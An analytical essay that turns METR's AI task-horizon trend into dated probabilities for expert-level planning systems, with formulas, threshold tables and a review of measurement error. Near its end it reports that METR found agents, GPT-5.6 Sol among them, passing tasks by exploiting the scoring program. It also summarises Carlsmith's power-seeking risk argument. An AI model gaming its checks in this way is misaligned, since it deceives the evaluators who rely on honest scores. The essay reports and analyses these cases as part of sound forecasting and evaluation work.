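# From AI task-horizon trends to dated probabilities for advanced-planning systems

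## What is measured and what is to be dated

An AI system's time horizon measures the length of work it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. The horizon of the best models doubles every few months, and forecasters extend that trend to estimate when AI systems will manage projects that take people weeks, months or years. Some also give dated probabilities, such as a 50% chance that an AI able to plan and carry out such projects will exist by the end of 2028. Extending the trend is only one of several steps needed to reach such a probability.

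### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules inferred only from examples, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. The researchers got most of these times by timing skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average. For 21 tasks, they estimated the time themselves.

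AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a language model plus the software that lets it run commands and act on the results. Agents complete tasks less often the longer those tasks take people. A curve fitted to each agent's successes and failures gives its 50% time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter.

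The 50% horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of successive models lie close to a straight line against their release dates, so they grow by a constant factor per unit of time. The doubling time is the calendar time that the horizon of the frontier, the best measured model at a given date, takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimate it at 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

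Newer estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR released an update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays an account in The Information, the update gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week. These figures are second-hand, but the work-week figure is close to Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, which Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, inferred his estimate from a general capability index, so it is weak confirmation.

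The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how many hours they take people. People often misread the chart of this trend, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes, citing MIT Technology Review. A common mistake is to take the horizon for the length of time an AI can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

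The horizon also does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do. The people whose times set the scale had no prior context for each task, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor, whereas an employee who knows the project is quicker. The tasks were self-contained and a program could score them; most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a later METR note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each failure will take more human labour to fix. He also reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

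Even within the test suite, a model with a two-hour horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. According to METR, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The claim to be dated

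Forecasting from a trend in task length requires a claim about the world to put a date on. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith argues in six premises that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. The premise about timing is the first, that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claim proved true.

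He defines a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks which, when done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. Many smaller systems can count as one if together they automate the tasks more or less fully.

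Agentic planning means making and executing plans to pursue objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is ordinary human planning, such as working out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then going. Even the Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it writes the plan in order to choose actions that promote its objectives.

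Strategic awareness requires a system's models of the world to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Such a system could answer questions about what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and it would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the game of Go.

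Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of "something like 65%". He based this on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion, and warned that his premises were not precise enough for the kind of forecasting that prediction markets require. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate of existential catastrophe by this route from about 5% to more than 10%, but he left the 65% in the text unchanged. METR's measurements came later, so he could not have used them for the 65%. A forecaster can now ask how far METR's trend should move that probability and what it implies for dates much earlier than 2070.

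METR's task-horizon measure bears most directly on advanced capability and agentic planning. The test suite covers engineering and hacking from Carlsmith's list, and its machine-learning tasks cover part of scientific research. It doesn't test political strategy or persuasion, which are also on the list. METR's timings come from skilled professionals, while Carlsmith's standard is the best humans. Succeeding half the time is a modest standard for matching either group.

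METR's rule about what counts as one task makes its measure useful for studying planning. A long task in METR's sense resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. An agent that completes longer tasks of the debugging kind is therefore keeping longer chains of dependent steps on course. The trend tracks the length of the plans a system can carry through. It cannot be used to date the beginning of planning, since AlphaGo already meets the bare definition of agentic planning.

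The task-horizon trend provides almost no evidence about strategic awareness. An agent can fix a simulation's input files or speed up a trading tool without having any view about power over people. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) links this part of Carlsmith's premise to a separate claim, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. That claim needs evidence other than task length in hours.

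The trend can therefore help to date an advanced-planning system, meaning an AI system that can make and carry out long plans in the real world at about expert human level. This definition keeps the capability and planning parts of Carlsmith's but drops strategic awareness. It also requires only about expert level, while his requires performance better than the best humans. A probability for an advanced-planning system therefore can't be used as a probability for his premise without further work.

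### From a trend to a crossing date

Suppose that the frontier horizon today is H₀ and that it doubles every D months. After t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Now pick a threshold horizon, the time horizon that a forecaster treats as sufficient for an advanced-planning system. Setting H(t) equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the crossing date, the date on which the extrapolated trend reaches it:

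crossing date = today's date + doubling time × log2(threshold horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come, and the doubling time turns them into months.

If the current horizon is 40 hours, the work week cited in reports of METR's update, and the threshold is 167 hours, a month of full-time work, the horizon must grow by a factor of 4.175, or 2.06 doublings. That would take 7.4 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 14.4 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from 20 November 2026, the trend would reach the threshold in early July 2027 or early February 2028.

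Both dates are earlier than the range Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025 for the same threshold, which ran from mid-2028 to mid-2031. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.4 doublings. If the newer reading is right, these took some nineteen months, or a little over four months each, so an extrapolation at seven months per doubling was bound to give dates that were too late. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its test suite.

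### From a crossing date to a dated probability

July 2027 is a crossing date, which doesn't give a probability on its own. A dated probability is the probability that something exists by a stated date. To get one, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the inputs are to take values that put the crossing by that date.

The end of 2027 is 13.4 months after 20 November 2026, and the trend has 2.06 doublings to go, so it crosses in time only if each doubling takes less than about 6.5 months. If the doubling time is the only uncertain input, the probability of a crossing by the end of 2027 is the probability that the forecaster gives to a doubling time below 6.5 months. That would be 100% for someone sure of a 3.6-month doubling time and zero for someone sure of seven months, but nobody should be sure of either.

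The current horizon is also uncertain, which spreads the dates further. If it is 20 hours rather than 40, the trend needs one more doubling. The four combinations of the two inputs give the following dates.

| Current horizon | Doubling time of 3.6 months | Doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 20 hours | October 2027 | September 2028 |

If the four cases have equal weight, purely for illustration, the probability that the trend has crossed 167 hours is 25% by the end of July 2027, 50% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of March 2028. It reaches 100% in September 2028, but only because the example has just four cases. A realistic distribution would include slower growth and a long tail of later dates.

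Even a correct probability of crossing is not yet the probability that an advanced-planning system exists. The threshold may be too low, or a system may get there by a route that the horizon misses. For any date, the probability that such a system exists is

P(crossed) × P(exists, given crossed) + P(not crossed) × P(exists, given not crossed)

If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of an advanced-planning system once the trend has crossed the threshold, and a 2% chance otherwise, the 50% chance of crossing by the end of 2027 implies a 21% chance that the system exists by then. A forecaster who thinks one of several thresholds must be sufficient can instead spread probability over them. Applying the 40% as well would count the same doubt twice.

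Forecasters publish distributions of this sort. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the best 50% horizon on software tasks at the end of that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as about 15 and her 80th as about 40. The 80th percentile implies a dated probability, a 20% chance of a horizon of about 40 hours or more by the end of 2026. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, which suggests that such distributions should be wider.

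The current horizon is one of the inputs that need an error range, and that range can be wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, enough to move a crossing date by 13 months at the fast doubling time and by about two years at the slow one. The doubling time matters more the further off the threshold is, because any error in it is repeated in every remaining doubling.

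The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the crossing comes earlier. A trend break, meaning a lasting change in the doubling time, can make the crossing earlier or later. A forecaster therefore has to assign probabilities both to a break happening before the threshold is reached and to its possible sizes.

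The benchmark-to-work gap is the factor by which a horizon on test tasks exceeds the horizon on real work at the same success rate. If the threshold refers to real work, the horizon on test tasks has to reach the threshold multiplied by this gap. A gap of ten adds 3.3 doublings, or about a year if each doubling takes 3.6 months. Naam argues from company data that the gap is well above ten and growing.

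The threshold horizon is also uncertain, but measuring today's models will not settle it. The forecaster must judge how long a task has to be for completing it to count as advanced planning, and each doubling of that length delays the crossing date by one doubling time.

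## Deciding which horizon would count as advanced planning

Forecasters have used thresholds ranging from one month of human work to three years, some at a 50% success rate and some at 80%. They chose these thresholds to predict when other kinds of AI would arrive, such as AI that could cause a catastrophe or replace a company's programmers. Anyone who borrows one of them for an advanced-planning system has to check whether the reason for choosing it also applies there.

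### The thresholds in use

Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the horizon at which AI systems might produce large economic value, or take catastrophic actions, by themselves. They draw partly on the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who defines a one-month AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for the same task. Ngo reasons that such a system would beat people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues also argue that new employees begin to produce value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn the context of a job as a new hire does, and then handle work that depends on it.

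Neither argument supports a threshold as precise as 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues point out that they extrapolate a horizon on software tasks, which falls short of Ngo's one-month AGI. They also cite a source that puts the length of onboarding anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, which would support a threshold of several months about as well. They conclude only that they cannot rule out that a system with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, would transform society. That is a good reason to watch for systems reaching a one-month horizon, but a weaker reason to think that any system past it plans like an expert. One month at 50% reliability therefore belongs near the low end of the range.

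Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set a stricter standard in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He uses one-month tasks at 80% reliability, because he thinks automation might substantially speed up AI research at about that point. His median estimate is that AI would fully automate research engineering about two years later, and he adds roughly three to eighteen months for the rest of AI research.

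Greenblatt also thinks that people use the same skills on tasks of a few months as on tasks of a few years, but that several months of work requires skills that a day or a week does not. If he is right, the natural threshold for advanced planning is a few months of work, perhaps 500 hours, and raising it to a year would add little. He expects horizons to lose their clear meaning beyond one month at 80% reliability, and some researchers argue that a general AI would have no finite horizon.

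The longest thresholds come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody had measured a year-long task. He revised his judgement of how long a horizon the job needs, presumably because a model with a horizon of hours was already doing so much of it.

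An automated coder is too demanding a standard for an advanced-planning system because it must replace a whole workforce, and too narrow because all its work is software. A one-year task horizon at 80% success is a reasonable upper figure for a forecaster who wants a system that can run large projects alone.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 3.6 doublings more than a working month of 167 hours. Choosing a year over a month therefore delays the crossing by 13 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and by 25 months if it doubles every seven. Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the constant four-month doubling time he then favoured. His median date for the automated coder moved by more than six months, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because he had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time and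 made other changes.

### Reliability as part of the threshold

A threshold of 167 hours is incomplete without a success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a chart of 50% horizons does not address reliable performance, and that there is still plenty of room for improvement on METR's tasks at success rates of 80% or 95%. Success on real work is lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates a 35% success rate for October 2026 on the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours. Marcus is right that the 50% figure alone does not show what a system can be trusted to do. A forecaster can allow for this by asking how much shorter the horizon becomes at a higher success rate.

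The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need, and that one failure ruins the whole task. Its success rate then declines exponentially with the length of the task, as a radioactive sample decays. If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of completing a task of length t is

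P(success) = e^(−λt)

Setting this equal to a required success rate p gives the horizon at that rate:

T(p) = −ln(p) / λ

The failure rate cancels when one horizon is divided by another, so

T(p) / T(q) = ln(p) / ln(q)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. This is consistent with the fact that three stretches of work with an 80% chance of success each will all succeed 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

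Each step up in reliability can then be restated as extra doublings, and so as a delay.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |

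Ord compared his curve with METR's by eye and found that his fits roughly as well overall, though better for some models and worse for others. His curve has one adjustable parameter, while METR's has two. He did not run a formal statistical test, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds on other tasks.

Ord's model fitted early agents better than later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, where the model predicts 3.1. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. All three results come from METR's first task suite. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double.

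The way METR fits its curve may explain some of this widening. The curve has one number for the agent's 50% horizon and another, β, for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio depends only on the steepness:

T(50%) / T(80%) = 4^(1/β)

When an agent starts to complete some very long tasks but still fails a few short ones, the fitted curve gets flatter. This can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent has not become worse at anything, so METR warns that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons. The ratio of 11 is also rough, because the interval around the 50% figure for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

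At a 99% success rate, the choice of curve affects the horizon far more than the data do. Ord's model would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's curve, with the steepness implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons, would give about seven seconds. Nobody can say which is closer, because measuring a 99% horizon would take, by METR's estimate, around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

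An advanced-planning system probably does not need a 99% success rate. Its definition requires about expert human level, and experts fail too. In Kwa and colleagues' data, skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, although METR says that many of the failures had nothing to do with difficulty. Retrying also raises the chance of success when someone can see that an attempt has failed. Two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give a 75% chance of at least one success.

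However, retrying would not help GPT-5 with the third of tasks near its horizon that it always failed. Many real plans, such as a negotiation or a product launch, allow only one attempt, and METR notes that some work is not worth automating below a success rate of about 98%. For a system that must carry out plans in the world, an 80% success rate is a sensible central choice, with some weight on 50% for work that is easy to check and repeat.

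### Why the 50% and 80% trends have similar slopes

Multiplying an 80% threshold by a fixed ratio gives the equivalent 50% threshold only if the two horizons grow at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found that they grew at nearly the same pace from 2019 to 2025, with doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. Cozmin Ududec treats this as a puzzle in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), since one might expect reliable success to improve more slowly than occasional success.

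Ududec, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides a long task into n steps, all of them necessary. Each step has a probability that the agent does it well enough, given that it has done the earlier ones well enough. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of completing the task. The same product can be written with a sum, by taking the negative logarithm of each probability, which he calls its surprisal:

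P(success) = e^(−total surprisal)

He then assumes that the total surprisal grows as a power of the length of the task, apart from some noise. Leaving out the noise, the total is a × n^α, where a reflects how error-prone the agent is on tasks of that kind and α how quickly trouble accumulates. The horizon at success rate p follows:

n(p) = (−ln(p) / a)^(1/α)

The ratio of two horizons depends on α but not on a. If newer models have a lower a and the same α, horizons at every success rate therefore grow by the same factor over the same period. Ord's model is the special case in which α equals 1, and he attributes the matching trends to a failure rate that halves every seven months.

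When α is below 1, the risk of failure at each step shrinks as the task goes on, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widens. The ratio of nearly 11 for Opus 4.5 corresponds to an α of about 0.48. People show a similar pattern. In METR's data, as Ord reads it, human success was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at twelve hours, whereas a constant failure rate would leave 6%. This implies an α of about 0.4 or less. A wide gap between the horizons could therefore be a good sign, if it means that an agent has learned to notice and recover from its mistakes, as people do.

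The slow decline could also be an artefact, since Ord shows that averaging over easy and hard tasks, or over strong and weak workers, produces it even if the failure rate is constant within each group. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeds every time or fails every time, which suggests that such differences between tasks matter a good deal.

Ududec's evidence for his own version is preliminary. Groups of models still do better or worse than METR's fitted curve predicts on the same tasks. His fit removed that pattern between models but left a similar one between tasks, and he has no precise definition of a step. The case for equal slopes is good enough to justify converting between success rates, but the conversion ratio needs an error range. A reasonable central value is 5, which is within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found. Ord's 3.1 and the 10.7 for Opus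 4.5 can serve as low and high values.

### Does a longer horizon show better planning?

In these models, halving an agent's failure rate doubles its horizon. The agent might halve its failure rate just by writing each line of code more accurately, without getting any better at deciding what to do. The trend would then be evidence of careful execution, and no horizon threshold would show that advanced planning had arrived.

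*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. The essay's other main objection is that METR's tasks all have precise, automatically checkable answers. Someone can write such a task only if they already know what a solution looks like, and many important problems are hard because nobody knows that.

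Bad planning also causes failures, which is the best reply to the point about execution. In a long debugging task, nobody gives the agent a list of steps, and choosing the wrong thing to investigate next can ruin the attempt as surely as a wrong line of code. In Ord's model, an agent that made a fatal planning error in just 1% of working hours could not exceed a 50% horizon of about 69 hours, even with perfect execution. To reach 167 hours, it would have to keep its total rate of fatal errors below about 0.4% an hour. A long horizon therefore implies a limit on the rate of fatal planning errors, at least on tasks that require planning.

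One reader of the essay adds that possible courses of action multiply with each step, so an agent on a long task must search selectively and revise its picture of the problem. This is also a partial answer to the complaint about time. Digging a canal by hand takes years and little thought, but METR's suite contains no such tasks.

Records of failed attempts offer some direct evidence about planning. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Failures from repeating an action that had not worked fell from 12 to 2. Dropping a failed approach and finding another is part of planning, so this was a relevant improvement. But failures from poor planning or a poor choice of tools rose from 4 to 6, and those from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. Planning errors therefore persisted as horizons grew, though the counts don't show that o1 planned worse,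 because its failures came on harder tasks.

The complaint about checkable answers is harder to rebut. A planner in business or politics often has to work out what would count as progress before it can make any, whereas in METR's tasks this is defined in advance. The tasks also don't involve going back and forth with a person. As METR points out, a three-year horizon could therefore mean replacing a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or doing the job with no help at all, and the data don't show which reading is right.

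A forecaster should therefore accept that the horizon measures only planning within a well-defined problem, and prefer a higher threshold because of what it leaves out. The forecaster should also assign some probability to the possibility that no horizon on tasks of this kind is enough.

### Writing the threshold as a distribution

Converting all the candidates to 50% horizons makes them comparable. If the 50% horizon is 5 times the 80% horizon, an 80% horizon of one month converts to 835 hours and an 80% horizon of one year converts to 10,000 hours. The dates below start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and assume a constant doubling time.

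| Threshold | Equivalent 50% horizon | Doublings to go | Crossing at 3.6 months per doubling | Crossing at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | 167 hours | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One month at 80% | 835 hours | 4.4 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| One year at 80% | 10,000 hours | 8.0 | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| Three years at 80% | 30,000 hours | 9.6 | October 2029 | June 2032 |

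Ord's ratio of 3.1 moves the 80% rows earlier by 0.7 of a doubling, and Opus 4.5's ratio of 10.7 moves them later by 1.1 doublings. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolated the 80% horizon directly, at 125 days per doubling, and estimated that it would reach one month in February 2029, between the two dates in the table.

Choosing a single row would hide most of the uncertainty. A forecaster who spreads probability over the thresholds should work in doublings rather than hours, because each doubling takes the same amount of time. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that 167 hours or less is enough and a 90% chance that 10,000 hours or less is enough. A normal distribution over the number of doublings that fits both probabilities has a median of about 1,300 hours and a standard deviation of 2.3 doublings.

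The probability that the trend has passed the true threshold by a given date is then the share of this distribution below the horizon reached by that date. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 520 hours by the end of 2027, which gives a probability of 29%. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches 150 hours, which gives 9%. By the end of 2028, these probabilities rise to 81% and 27%. A fixed threshold of 167 hours would have given 100% and 0% for the end of 2027.

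These figures assume that some threshold is sufficient. If the forecaster gives a 20% chance that no threshold is, the probabilities for the end of 2028 fall to 65% and 22%. That 20% already covers systems that pass the threshold but still fall short, so it replaces any separate discount for them. The forecaster should also record whether the hours refer to test tasks or to real work. If the forecaster has already raised the threshold because test tasks are too easy, correcting for this again later would count it twice.

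The forecaster can also update the distribution as the frontier horizon grows. If the horizon passes 835 hours and it is clear that no advanced-planning system exists, the forecaster discards the part of the distribution below 835 hours and rescales the rest. The median threshold then rises from about 1,300 hours to about 2,900, and the probability that no threshold is sufficient rises from 20% to 29%.

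## Reading the current horizon and its error

Most of the crossing dates so far start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. Any such horizon depends on METR's choice of tasks, its figures for how long people take to do them, and the form of the curve it fits. An error in any of these moves the crossing date.

### From test runs to a horizon

For most of 2026 METR used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1. Its 228 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks, include 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST set, and five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench set. When METR (2026) introduced this suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

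METR times people on its tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as four hours long. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

An agent then makes six to eight separate attempts at each task. Software and staff search the records for attempts that passed by cheating, such as by exploiting the scoring program, and reviewers decide how to score them. Every attempt finally counts as a pass or a fail.

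In a note from March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the curve it fits to these results. For an agent with 50% horizon h, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This simplifies to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and the slope β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a lone task instead of 16 times.

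METR estimates h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes implies a β of roughly 0.6, which is a gentle slope. On tasks four times as long as h, the curve still predicts a 30% success rate. A gentle slope makes h hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, h would be nearly 17 hours.

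METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by resampling the data. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks inside each chosen family and the attempts at each chosen task. After each round of draws, it recomputes the weights and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

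The interval therefore covers chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and in how the agent did on them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. But every round of the bootstrap uses the same human times, the same form of curve, and the same reviewer decisions about cheating, so the published interval doesn't include errors in any of these.

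### The form of the curve

METR found one mistake of this kind in its own work. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included a regularization penalty on the square of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong agent passes most of the suite, and a flatter curve through its results reaches 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon was inflated. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. In an interview with Lee, METR's Joel Becker recalled a horizon of 14 and a half hours for Opus 4.6, presumably from before the fix. The corrected figure is 17% lower.

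Occasional failures on very short tasks still flatten the curve in a similar way, because a single failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success heavily penalizes the fit. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

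METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by as much as 35% and raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%. Of the methods METR tested, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, a ratio of 5.2. This supports using a factor of 5 to convert between the two horizons, and it suggests that noise in the slope accounts for much of the standard fit's ratio of about 10.

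Another assumption is that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead used a spline, a flexible curve, to convert human time into difficulty, with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere the relation is close to METR's straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their horizons also predicted held-out results better.

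In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) had already said that some kind of spline would be better for estimating 80% horizons, and that it had kept the simpler curve partly to keep the method easy to understand. The flat stretch matters little for a frontier model, whose horizon is far above 30 minutes, but it matters more when older models are used to estimate how fast horizons grow.

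### When the hard tasks ran out

A suite reaches saturation when it has too few tasks hard enough to bound the best models' time horizons. The hardest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours. One of them is to fix a four-wheeled robot's control algorithm so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in the suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours.

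The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, running from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, because some rounds of the bootstrap leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed. With so few of those failures in the sample, the fitted curve falls slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have given a horizon of eight or 20 hours.

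METR saw the same sensitivity when it dropped its public tasks. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, which would have been an obvious explanation for the drop. METR interprets the result as showing that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on the measured horizon.

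On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that is little reason for more confidence, because resampling cannot make up for tasks missing from the suite, and the curve has no data beyond 30 hours.

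Mythos exceeded the suite's range only at the 50% success level, as Marcus points out. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos, well inside the range that the tasks cover. A forecaster whose threshold is an 80% horizon can start from that number and avoid most of the saturation problem. But the 80% figure still depends on the slope of the curve, and therefore on how the model did on very short tasks.

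For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring of runs in which the model cheated affected the horizon estimate more than all the uncertainty the bootstrap measures. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs. Counting them as failures gives the lowest estimate, counting them as successes gives the highest, and discarding them would give something in between. The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is 17 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling, or 32 months at seven months per doubling.

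For dating an advanced-planning system, it is most sensible to score runs that exploited the scorer as failures, because the agent did not carry out the plan that the task required. This probably understates what the model could do without cheating, since it may have cheated on some tasks that it was able to solve. Discarding those runs would make the horizon too long if agents cheat more often on tasks they can't otherwise do, because it would remove many would-be failures. A forecaster can reasonably put most weight on a value near 11 hours, leave some for 71, and ignore 270, which is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

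### Longer tasks and the error in human times

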